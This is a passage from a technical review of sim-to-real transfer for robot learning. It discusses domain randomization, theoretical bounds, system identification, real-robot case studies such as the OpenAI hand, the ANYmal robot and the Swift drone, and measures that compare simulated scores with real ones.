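where $\xi$ is one complete set of parameter values and $\nu$ is the distribution the engineers chose. If the ranges are wide enough, the real robot may be no stranger to the policy than one more draw.

Liu and David distinguish two types of domain randomization. Visual randomization changes what the agent sees, such as lighting, textures and backgrounds. Dynamics randomization varies properties such as mass and friction, which changes what happens when the agent acts.

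### Random images

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tested visual randomization on a neural network that locates an object on a table from a single camera image. They trained it on simulated images that were not meant to look realistic. They gave every surface a random colour, gradient or checker pattern, put up to ten other objects on the table, and varied the lights and the camera position. Since the object's colour kept changing, the network could recognize the object only by its shape and size.

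The average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real photographs of eight simple shapes. A robot arm used two of these networks to pick up objects from cluttered tables and succeeded in 38 of 40 attempts.

Accuracy dropped considerably when training used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. When the training images showed no other objects, the error on cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. Even with full randomization, the networks were more accurate on simulated images than on real ones, with errors of 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation.

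*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared five kinds of variation for vision-language-action models. Varying the table height and camera position helped more than varying the background, lighting and clutter, and varying all five together worked best.

Tobin's network estimated positions but did not choose actions, so it could not steer towards situations that the simulator simulates inaccurately. Dynamics randomization is a harder test because the policy's actions affect which situations arise.

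### Random physics

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained policies to push a puck to a target with a seven-jointed robot arm. They randomized 95 parameters, many over very wide ranges. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its default value, and the damping of each joint from a fifth to twenty times. They drew most values once per episode but varied the sensor noise and the time between actions at every step. Training took about 100 million simulated steps, or eight hours on a 100-core cluster.

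| Policy | Success in randomized simulators | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized, shown the last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomized, without memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomized, without memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The two policies without memory had the same kind of network, but only one was trained with randomization. That one succeeded in 8 of 12 real trials and the other in none of 10, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The evidence for memory is weaker, because chance could explain the difference between 25 successes in 28 trials and 14 in 20.

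The experiment doesn't show whether randomization prevented exploitation. Peng and colleagues mention that policies tend to exploit a simulator's peculiarities, but don't check whether the failed policy relied on something physically impossible. That policy may only have been fragile, for instance because it was tuned to the wrong masses and delays.

### Why memory helps

A policy with memory can work out which simulator it is in and adjust. Suppose a puck slides easily in half the simulators and sticks in the other half. A gentle push works only on the slippery puck, a hard push works only on the sticky one, and each push that works earns one point. If a policy sees only the puck's current position, it can't average more than 50 points over 100 pushes. A policy with memory can try one push, see how far the puck moves and switch if necessary, so it loses at most one point.

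Peng and colleagues used a recurrent network for the policy, which keeps a running summary of past states and actions. They never gave the policy the true parameter values, but during training they gave them to a second network that estimated future returns to guide the policy's improvement. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) concludes from several earlier experiments that using the simulator's true values as a training signal helps policies transfer.

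Memory also changes the effect of randomization on exploits. In the earlier example, an exploit earns 50 in one simulator version out of twenty and nothing in the rest, while an honest policy always earns 10. Without memory, the exploit averages only 2.5, so the honest policy scores higher. A policy with memory could test for the flaw at the start of each episode, exploit it where it exists and behave honestly elsewhere, for an average of almost 12. On a real robot without the flaw, this policy would earn nearly 10. Its simulated score is therefore a little too high, but the exploit does no harm unless the test damages something.

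### A limit on the loss

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, worked out how much return a policy trained this way can lose in reality. They model the simulator as a set of $M$ environments that have the same states, actions and rewards but different dynamics. Each training episode uses one, drawn with equal probability. The real environment is an unknown member of this set. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return, $\pi_{\text{DR}}$, and that its actions can depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode.

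Their measure compares a policy with the best one for the real environment:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{real}}(\pi') - J_{\text{real}}(\pi).$$

Like the optimality gap, this measures the policy and not its simulated score, which may still be inflated when the gap is small.

If every step earns between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed the number of steps $H$. A gap that grows in proportion to $H$ means that the policy keeps losing a fixed share of the reward however long it runs. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap grows more slowly than this:

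$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}}) = O\Big(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\Big).$$

Here $D$ is an upper bound on the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other by the quickest route. Without such a bound, the gap can be of order $H$, because some mistakes are permanent. For example, a robot might have to go through one of two one-way doors before it has any evidence about which environment it is in.

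The proof starts with a different policy, designed to learn about its environment as it goes. Let $C$ be the most that this policy loses in any of the $M$ environments, compared with the best policy for that environment. Since $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ has the highest average return, its average loss is also at most $C$:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{loss}_i(\pi_{\text{DR}}) \le C.$$

Its losses therefore add up to at most $MC$. No loss is negative, so the loss in the real environment is at most $MC$. Chen and colleagues construct a learning policy for which $C$ is of order $D\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$, and multiplying by $M$ gives the result.

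The rate is encouraging, but the bound itself is large. Ignoring the hidden constant, take $D = 1$, the smallest possible value, and $M = 10$. At 10,000 steps the bound is about 10,700, which exceeds $H$ and so is uninformative. At a million steps it is about 127,000, or 13% of $H$. Peng's arm took about 25 actions a second, so a million steps would last about 11 hours, but its real trials lasted only 200 steps. Peng's simulator also had far more than ten versions, since 95 parameters give about $4 \times 10^{28}$ combinations even with only two possible values each.

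The bound describes the worst case, and a particular policy may do much better. If every two environments differ clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows only with powers of $\log H$. But Chen and colleagues prove that, for long enough episodes, for every policy there is a set of $M$ environments in which the gap is on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$.

For parameters that vary continuously, the bound also divides by the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one. Suppose ten parameters matter and each independently has a 50% chance of landing near its real value. All ten will do so in about one draw out of 1,024, which makes the bound about a thousand times larger. Very wide ranges therefore weaken the guarantee, even though they are more likely to include the real values.

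*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) points out that the known bounds of this kind require a finite number of actions, while most robots take continuous commands. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) covers continuous commands, but only for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. It shows that with a well-chosen distribution and plenty of real data, randomization improves as quickly as the standard method of estimating the parameters and treating the estimates as exact.

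### Errors in no randomized parameter

The proof depends on the real environment being one of the $M$ simulated environments. Otherwise, the sum in the proof does not include the real environment's loss, and the result does not apply to it. As in the earlier comparison with overfitting, a policy that exploits a flaw common to every simulated version can have zero loss in all $M$ environments and still fail on the robot.

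Peng and colleagues' other results show how much one missing parameter can matter. They trained more policies with memory and left out one kind of randomization each time:

| What they left out | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 of 28 |
| Variation in the mass of the arm's parts | 14 of 22 |
| Variation in the puck's friction | 13 of 27 |
| Variation in the time between actions | 5 of 17 |
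| Sensor noise | 3 of 12 |

Widely varying dozens of other parameters did not make up for a fixed delay or perfect sensors. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a similar result for a four-legged robot, where randomization was not enough until the engineers improved their model of the motors.

A simulator doesn't need a separate parameter for every real effect, though. Peng and colleagues attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which made it slide more easily and changed how it touched the table. The simulation didn't include the packet, yet the policy with memory succeeded in 91% of trials, probably because the packet's effects were similar enough to variations used in training. The arm was also poorly calibrated, and its joints moved quite differently from the simulated ones when given the same commands.

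Even so, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that neither narrow nor wide randomization ranges cover contact the simulator does not model, and concludes that engineers have to test transfer directly on the robot.

### Deciding when to stop training

Muratore and colleagues used the optimality gap to decide when a policy has trained on enough simulator versions. Their algorithm, SPOTA, works as follows:

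1. Draw a few simulators, five at first, and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw 20 new sets of simulators and train a reference policy on each set, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the simulators that the reference trained on, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and record the difference in their returns.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the average difference. Stop if it is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, repeat with more simulators.

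The reference policies have an advantage because they are evaluated in the simulators they trained on. If training always found the best policy, this would make the estimated gap too large on average, and the algorithm would tend to train more than necessary. In practice, the references start from the candidate, and training may get stuck and leave them little better than it, which makes the estimate too small. When a reference does worse than the candidate, SPOTA checks the other references for a better one and counts the difference as zero if there is none.

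The tests of SPOTA used two laboratory machines. The ball-balancer tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the cart-pole moves a cart to keep a pole upright. One baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained in a single simulator set to the manufacturer's figures. The other was EPOpt, which randomizes the simulator and trains on the lowest-scoring episodes, here the worst fifth.

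The PPO policies worked in simulation but failed in 38 of 40 real trials on the ball-balancer and in all 10 on the cart-pole. The SPOTA and EPOpt policies transferred in most cases. This is good evidence for randomization on these two machines, but weaker evidence for the stopping rule, because the EPOpt policies transferred without one.

SPOTA also takes a lot of computation. Each round trains 21 policies, and only about a fifth of the simulated experience goes into the one that will run on the machine. The extra training gives the engineer an estimate of how far that policy falls short on new draws from the same distribution.

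The estimate does not cover errors outside that distribution. All the policies had a larger reality gap on the real cart-pole than on the ball-balancer, and Muratore and colleagues suspect the cause was a worn plastic gear that their simulator did not model. They write that no existing method can estimate transfer to an environment from an unknown distribution.

### Training against the worst case

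EPOpt concentrates on difficult episodes because a good average can hide complete failure in some simulators. Adversarial methods go further. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Aljalbout and colleagues include in their review, a second agent trains at the same time and applies disturbances to make the first one fail. Another approach trains the policy on whichever member of a set of simulators gives it the lowest return. In its purest form, the goal becomes

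$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\xi}\; J(\pi, \xi).$$

Optimizing for the worst results instead of the average makes unreliable exploits much less attractive. Suppose a policy without memory can either use an exploit that earns 50 where it works and 0 elsewhere, or behave honestly and always earn 10. With twenty equally likely simulators, an optimizer that maximizes the average rejects the exploit only if it fails in more than 16 of them. One that maximizes the average of the worst fifth rejects it if it fails in at least four, and one that maximizes the single worst result rejects it if it fails in at least one. All three accept an exploit that works in all twenty.

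Worst-case training has drawbacks too. In simulated tests by Muratore and colleagues, EPOpt performed somewhat worse under normal conditions but better under difficult ones, such as low friction. They also warn that an unrestricted adversary can create situations in which the agent can't win and so learns nothing.

### The cost of wide ranges

Wide ranges can make a policy cautious even when the goal is a good average. Suppose a robot has to choose one speed for carrying a tray. It scores points equal to its speed if it doesn't slip and loses 10 points if it does, and the real floor allows speeds up to 10. If the simulated limits are spread evenly between 8 and 12, the best choice is 8. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 18, the best choice is 4, although the average limit is still 10. A policy with memory could start slowly and speed up as it learned about the floor.

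Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, measured a similar drawback on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator, with a mass and length unknown to the learner, stood in for a real pendulum. They varied the number of test runs used to estimate the mass and length, and how widely they randomized around the estimates. Returns were negative, and higher values were better.

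Without test runs or randomization, the average return was −771. Ten test runs raised it to −344, and further runs made little difference. When there were any test runs, adding randomization made the policy worse. Without test runs, randomizing over a range wide enough to include the true values gave −749, barely above the −771 baseline, so such a range can still produce a poor policy.

The test favoured measurement. With the right two numbers, the training simulator would have matched the target exactly, so there were no shared flaws. Rizvi and Tomar also used soft actor-critic, an algorithm whose policies normally have no memory, and acknowledge that the widest ranges may have needed longer training. Randomization without measurements did help when they moved the true values further from the initial guess.

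Another survey, also called *Physical AI* (2026), reports that moderate variation around a well-chosen value often works better than a single estimate. A little variation can protect a policy from small effects that no parameter captures. The pendulum experiment had no such effects, which may explain the disagreement.

Engineers usually choose the ranges by hand, and training can fail if the ranges are too wide, as Jakobi found with the gantry robot. Rizvi and Tomar found that very wide ranges produced pathological dynamics, so they limited the width. Automatic domain randomization widens the ranges as the policy improves, but it can vary only the parameters the engineers selected.

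### Fitting ranges to real data

Recordings from the real robot can replace some of this guesswork. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, studied methods that fit the distribution before training begins. Given $n$ recorded transitions from state $s_i$ to $s_i'$ after action $a_i$, these methods choose the distribution $p$ that makes the recordings most likely:

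$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[P_{\xi}(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i)\big].$$

They prove that, under certain conditions, the fitted distribution narrows to the true parameter values as the amount of data grows. The randomization therefore gradually disappears, leaving a single calibrated simulator.

One condition is that the recordings contain enough information. If a robot only pushes a box along a level floor at constant speed, the force it needs depends on the box's mass multiplied by its friction coefficient. A light, rough box and a heavy, smooth one can then produce the same recordings, even though the robot would need different forces to lift them. Without enough information, the method can only narrow the possibilities to those that fit the recordings equally well. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026)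 designs test movements that separate the effects of different parameters.

Measured parameters have also worked on real legged robots. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) reports that fitting the simulator to data from a four-legged robot and a humanoid gave more accurate movement and better task performance than domain randomization.

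Some setting of the simulator must also match reality. Fickinger and colleagues show that if none does, the fitted distribution approaches the one that best explains the recordings, so more data of the same kind won't remove the error. As with learned simulators, a good fit is also little evidence of accuracy in states that the recordings do not contain.

Other methods run policies on the robot while choosing the distribution. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes SimOpt, which adjusts the distribution until simulated movements match real ones, and BayRn, which searches for the distribution whose policies earn the highest return on the robot. BayRn has an advantage when no parameter controls the flaw, because a distribution that leads to an exploit that fails on the robot will score low, and the search can try another. But every score requires real trials, and the search will fail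 if the exploit is the best strategy under every distribution it can try.

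## Successful transfers to real robots

The strongest evidence that engineers can limit simulator exploitation comes from policies that were trained in simulation and then performed difficult tasks on real robots. A policy that scored well in simulation because it exploited a flaw would probably have failed on the robot. But a successful transfer doesn't show which precaution mattered, so the most useful studies also include ablations, in which researchers leave out one precaution at a time and measure how much worse the result is.

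### A robot hand and a block

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy trained at OpenAI to turn a block in the palm of a five-fingered robot hand. Each time the block reached a target orientation, the policy received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row.

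The policy was trained entirely in MuJoCo and ran on the real hand with no further training, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer. In ten real trials, it reached between 1 and 50 targets in a row, with a median of 13, compared with 50 in simulation.

The simulator was wrong in known ways. It applied torque directly to the joints, whereas tendons move the real joints, and it treated the fingertips as rigid. The researchers measured what they could and randomized masses, friction and other parameters around the measured values. They also added effects that MuJoCo lacks, such as delays, slack in the motors and small random pushes on the block.

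The researchers also restricted what the policy could observe. The real fingertips contain touch sensors that measure the pressure of a fluid in a small balloon, and that pressure also depends on the temperature and the weather. A simulator can easily compute whether a finger is touching the block, but not what the real sensor would read. The researchers therefore withheld touch readings from the policy so that it couldn't come to rely on a badly simulated sensor.

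To see which precautions mattered, they trained further policies without some of them and ran each one ten times on the real hand:

| Left out of training | Median targets reached | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 18.8 |
| Sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| Random physical parameters | 2 | 3.5 |
| Added effects such as delays and slack | 2 | 3.5 |
| All of these | 0 | 1.1 |

The researchers alternated between the five policies during testing, so wear on the hand should have affected them about equally. Randomization clearly helped on real hardware, but the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach a level that took 3 years without it.

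As with Peng's puck-pushing arm, the failed policies may have been fragile rather than exploiting flaws in the simulator. The same doubt applies to most of the ablations below, because researchers usually report how well a policy performed but not whether its simulated behaviour was physically possible.

The method worked less well with a ball than with the block, and the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest this may be because they had not randomized the parameters for rolling, or because a ball is more sensitive to details the simulator left out, such as the screw holes in the hand.

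### The Rubik's cube and automatic domain randomization

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) gave the same kind of hand a harder task. Ordinary software computed the moves that would solve the cube, and the policy had to carry them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

For the block, the team had chosen the random ranges by hand, going back and forth between the simulator and the robot. Automatic domain randomization replaces some of this work. Training starts in a single simulator set to measured values, so every range has zero width. The program regularly sets one parameter to the end of its range, draws the others at random and runs the policy. After 240 such episodes it compares the average number of successes, $\bar p$, with two thresholds. For the upper end $\phi_i^H$ of parameter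 $i$'s range, the rule is

$$\phi_i^H \leftarrow \begin{cases} \phi_i^H + \Delta & \text{if } \bar p \ge 20, \\ \phi_i^H - \Delta & \text{if } \bar p \le 10, \\ \phi_i^H & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta$ is a small fixed step. The lower end moves in the opposite direction. The ranges therefore widen only as fast as the policy learns to cope. By the end of training, gravity in the simulator varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. The rule responds only to simulated scores, so the ranges would also keep widening for a policy that exploited a flaw shared by every version.

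To test the policies, the team started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it with a fixed sequence, which is as hard as solving a cube scrambled that way. The full sequence took 43 steps, made up of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. The half-length test took 22 steps, including 15 quarter turns. Each policy had ten real trials, again zero-shot:

| Training | Source of face angles | Mean steps | Half scramble | Full scramble |
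|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, best policy | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same best policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%. But the full test was close to the hardest possible, since almost every scrambled cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter turns. One failed trial also stopped just one step short.

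The table can't show how much automatic randomization helped, because the successful policies also trained for much longer. A fairer comparison comes from the block task, where Akkaya and colleagues tested each policy 500 times in simulation and 10 times on the hand:

| Ranges | Training time | Mean in simulation | Mean on the real hand | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 | 39.8 |
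| Automatic | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 | 19.6 |
| Automatic | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 | 31.2 |
| Automatic | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 27.2 |
| Automatic, best policy | Longer, with more computing | 46.7 | 32.0 | 14.7 |

The two policies that trained for 13.8 days used the same computing power and the same settings apart from the ranges. Their simulated scores were almost equal, but the policy with the slightly lower score did about five times as well on the real hand.

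More training also raised the real-world score here, whereas Birattari's swarm controllers got worse on real robots as evolution continued. The difference may be due to this simulator changing throughout training, but the experiment can't confirm that because the ranges and the amount of training grew together.

### Measurement and repair

Randomization worked much better around an accurate starting point. Engineers find one by system identification, which means fitting the simulator's parameters to measurements from the real machine. The OpenAI team sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands and adjusted the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the difference between the joint positions $q$:

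$$\min_{\theta} \sum_t \big\| q_{\text{real}}(t) - q_{\text{sim}}(t;\theta) \big\|^2.$$

The recordings also revealed a fault in the old simulator that changing its settings could not correct. The last two joints of each simulated finger bent together by about the same amount, whereas on the real hand, as on a human one, the inner of the two bends first. The team added a tendon and pulleys to the simulated fingers before fitting the parameters. On a simplified cube, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 face turns over ten real trials, while one trained in the corrected simulator averaged 14.3.

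The team took few measurements of the cube. They built the simulated cube from 26 rigid pieces and bevelled the edges because perfectly cubic pieces jammed too easily. A real cube is slightly elastic, and MuJoCo imitated this well enough because it lets touching bodies sink into each other a little. This error in the contact physics was therefore harmless, even useful, for this task.

Corrections of this kind can go out of date. In 2019 the team retested the original block policy on the hand, which they had since modified, for instance by extending the rubber on the fingertips. The policy averaged 4.0 targets, down from 18.8. Similarly, Aljalbout and colleagues list wear among the causes of the reality gap because it changes a robot's stiffness and the slack in its joints after engineers have measured them.

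OpenAI's earlier hand worked inside a cage fitted with cameras, while the hand in *DeXtreme* (2022) turned objects in an open laboratory. The *DeXtreme* hand also had to turn them to arbitrary orientations, not only those with a flat face upwards.

### A learned model of the motors

Sometimes the part of a robot that matters most is too complicated to describe with a few parameters. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. Its rigid parts behave much as textbook mechanics predicts. But at each of its 12 joints, a command passes through several layers of software, a motor and a spring before it produces torque, and these add delays and other effects that are very hard to model.

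The researchers recorded commands and torques on the real ANYmal robot and trained a neural network to predict the torques from the commands. In the simulator, this network computed the torques and standard rigid-body physics computed the resulting movement. The policies trained there worked on the real robot without further training. One followed commands for five minutes without a failure. In a running test, the robot's average speed was off by 2.2%, compared with about 1.1% in simulation. Another policy beat ANYmal's previous speed record by 25%.

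In a 30-second test with random commands, Hwangbo and colleagues' controller had an average speed error of 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best existing controller. These results come from continuous runs, so they measure accuracy better than they measure how often the robot fails. The researchers also tried simpler motor models and concluded that an analytical model of such motors was not accurate enough to train a high-performance controller.

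This success contrasts with the results of the learned simulators of ANYmal described earlier, which predicted the whole robot's movement from recordings that contained no falls. Hwangbo's network predicted only torques, and the simulator used the laws of mechanics to calculate whether a leaning robot would fall. Those laws also hold for postures that nobody has recorded. The optimizer probably had much less to exploit because the network learned only the part that is hard to model analytically.

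### A racing drone

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone trained in a simulator whose physics and sensor models were both corrected with real data. Swift raced against three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates, using only its onboard camera and motion sensors. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also recorded the fastest race time, by half a second. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower.

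The team first trained a policy in an ordinary simulator and flew it around the real track, with an external camera system supplying the drone's exact position. They compared these flights with the simulator's predictions and with what the drone's own sensors reported. They then added the differences to the simulator. In simplified form,

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t) + r(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t = g(s_t) + e_t,$$

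where $r$ is the correction to the physics, $g(s_t)$ is what perfect sensors would report and $e_t$ is a random error that imitates the real ones. Finally, they continued training in the corrected simulator.

The final policy was not trained on the physical drone, so the transfer was zero-shot in the narrow sense. But the corrections to the simulator came from real flights on the track where Swift later raced. They were especially useful against exploitation because the data came from states that an optimized policy visits. Further training could still have moved the policy to states with no data, but that training began from a policy that could already fly the course.

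The corrections did not extend far beyond those conditions. Swift's vision system relied on the track looking as it had during data collection, so a change in lighting could make it fail. Human pilots coped with such changes. They could also keep flying after a crash, which Swift had not been trained to do.

Feedback probably helped as well. Swift's policy chose each command from the drone's latest estimated position, so it could correct small errors before they built up. Some conventional controllers matched or beat Swift in simulations with simple physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position, but their performance collapsed under realistic conditions. Those that followed a precomputed path were especially sensitive to the change.

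### Humanoids that walk and carry

By 2025, researchers had extended zero-shot transfer to humanoids that combine walking with handling objects. In *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025), a Unitree G1 humanoid walked between two tables, put down one object, picked up another and turned around to repeat the cycle. It succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive real trials, or 92%. If the trials were independent, the true rate is probably between 81% and 97%. An expert operating the robot by remote control succeeded every time but took slightly longer per cycle, 21.4 seconds compared with 20.2 when the robot ran autonomously. A novice operator succeeded 73% of the time.

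The policy sent speed and posture commands to an existing controller that kept the robot balanced, instead of controlling the leg motors directly. Xue and colleagues write that this limited the robot to a safe and reliable range of movements. An optimizer that can set only speed and posture has little opportunity to discover exploits like the twitching of Sims's swimmers.

The team also measured the parts that transferred badly. The hand's motors have high gear ratios, which made the simulated fingers move quite differently from the real ones. They therefore replayed one real grasp in simulation and adjusted the fingers' stiffness, damping and inertia until the movements matched. They also aligned the simulated camera with the real one, then randomized its position, the lighting, the materials and the image quality.

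The evidence for individual precautions is weaker than it is for the OpenAI hand. Success fell by 35% without visual randomization, but the team measured this in a simulator that included all the random variation. The result therefore shows that a policy performs better under variation it has trained on, but not how much randomization helped on the robot.

### Grasping by force

A robot hand holding fragile objects has to control its grip force, which depends on friction and contact, the parts of physics that simulators model worst. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, describes two policies that transferred zero-shot to a real five-fingered hand. One grasps objects with a force the user chooses, and the other repeatedly turns a cube by 90 degrees.

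Policies trained by picking objects up from a table often exploited the simulator's unrealistic friction, for example by holding an object in a precarious two-finger pinch. Such grasps failed on the real hand. The paper calls this reward hacking, although the flaw was in the simulated physics. To fix it, the team changed the task and left the friction model much as it was. They turned the simulated palm upwards and dropped objects into it, which favoured grasps that wrap several fingers around the object. They also randomized friction.

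The training reward included penalties for violent motion. For grasping, these had the form

$$-\,w_1 \|a_t - a_{t-1}\|^2 - w_2 \|\dot q_t\|^2,$$

where $a_t$ is the command, $\dot q_t$ the speed of the joints, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the size of the penalties. Sudden changes of command and fast joint movements both cost reward. Penalties like these make many flaws in contact and integration less profitable, because such flaws often pay off only when something moves quickly. They do nothing about a slow exploit such as a gentle pinch with too much friction.

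The hand has no torque sensors, so the team used motor current as a substitute. They pressed on the real and simulated fingertips and found that contact force rose almost in proportion to current on the real hand and to torque in simulation. They divided each quantity by its maximum to put both on a scale from 0 to 1, so the policy could use the real current in place of the simulated torque. During training, the team also randomized the slack in the gears and the loss of torque at high speed.

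In ten real trials, the cube policy averaged 25.1 successful turns in a row, compared with 1.1 for a version without touch information. Withholding badly simulated sensors, as OpenAI did, can therefore hurt performance, and it may be better to simulate them well enough to use. OpenAI's hand could partly do without touch because external cameras tracked its fingertips precisely.

For grasping, *Closing the Reality Gap* shows that grip force rose roughly in line with the command and that the hand could hold unfamiliar objects, but it gives no success rate. The ablations on the real hand compared kinds of sensor information, so they don't show how much the new training set-up or the penalties reduced exploitation of simulator flaws.

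### Known remedies or favourable conditions

These results can be read as showing that simulator flaws are an ordinary engineering problem. Teams working on hands, legs, drones and humanoids used many of the same remedies, and none needed a fully accurate simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues say that exact replication is neither achievable nor necessary. The best support for this reading comes from OpenAI's block experiments, in which the team removed or changed precautions and measured the effect on a real hand. The team's best 2019 policy also beat its 2018 result by a wide margin, although the new simulator had not been tuned specifically for the block.

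On a more sceptical reading, the successes depended on favourable conditions, starting with the chance to fail repeatedly. A dropped block costs almost nothing, and even a crashed drone is fairly cheap. The 2018 paper credits its transfer to randomization, calibration, memory and large-scale training. The 2019 paper adds that the earlier result needed a lot of manual tuning and constant checks on the robot. The Rubik's cube policy trained for months while the team kept improving the simulator. Seo and colleagues describe the same cycle of failure and repair as normal practice for humanoids. Engineers can't work this way when they get only one real attempt, as with a spacecraft landing.

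The physics was also mostly well understood, since rigid legs, propellers and blocks are easier to simulate than cloth or food. Xue and colleagues argue that scooping rice and handling noodles would each need separate, careful tuning, and that for some tasks a few days of human demonstrations can be more effective than months of work on a simulator. They think there is a reliable method for legged locomotion, based on randomizing a limited number of parameters, but not for manipulation. They also warn that detailed rewards can lead policies to exploit the simulator.

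Published results also make transfer look more reliable than it is, because papers rarely report how many earlier policies failed on the robot. The published successes therefore can't show how often the remedies work.

The sceptical reading better fits the evidence on how these teams succeeded. The remedies work, but engineers mostly learned which ones they needed by watching policies fail on hardware. The fall from 18.8 to 4.0 after changes to the hand is hard to explain if the original recipe had made the policy broadly robust. The engineering view could still be right about the future, since each repair adds to what the next team knows.

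If the remedies are mature, first attempts on a new robot should usually succeed. Readers could see how often they do if teams logged every policy they put on a robot, along with the score they expected.

A stronger test would fix the tasks in advance, including some with cloth or loose grains, and give several teams the same published methods. Some teams would get no trials on a real robot before the final test, others ten and others a hundred, and all would publish their results. If the teams with no trials did nearly as well as the rest, that would suggest success was due to the methods, whereas a steep rise in success with the number of trials would suggest it was due mainly to repeated repair.

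Neither test would show whether the remedies still work with a stronger optimizer. To find out, researchers could keep a successful simulator and its randomization ranges fixed, train for ten times as long, and test policies from several stages of training on the robot. If scores fell on the robot while they kept rising in simulation, that would mean the original training had stopped before it found the simulator's remaining flaws.

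## Studies comparing simulated scores with real ones

Many developers train policies on recordings from real robots and use a simulator only to score the policies. To find out how good a test the simulator is, researchers run the same policies in simulation and on a robot and compare the scores.

### Measuring agreement

Let $S_i$ be the success rate of policy $i$ in simulation and $R_i$ its success rate on the robot, with averages $\bar S$ and $\bar R$ over all $N$ policies. The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation,

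$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)(R_i - \bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}},$$

which is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if they have no linear relationship. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks, so it depends only on their order.

Neither measure shows how much a wrong order costs. It hardly matters if a simulator swaps two policies that really succeed 70% and 71% of the time, but it matters a lot if the real rates are 20% and 80%. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

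$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if two policies rank in a different order in simulation than on the robot, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real score between that policy and any policy misranked against it, then averages these maximums over all policies. Lower values are better.

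Here is a made-up example with four policies:

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 10% |
| B | 45% | 40% |
| C | 85% | 70% |
| D | 75% | 80% |

The Pearson correlation is 0.97, the Spearman correlation is 0.8 and the MMRV is 0.05. These are good results, but an engineer who trusts the simulator will choose C, whose real success rate is 10 points lower than D's. For C and D alone, the correlation is −1 because the simulator ranks them in the wrong order. The overall correlation is high mainly because A and B are far behind, which the engineer may have known already.

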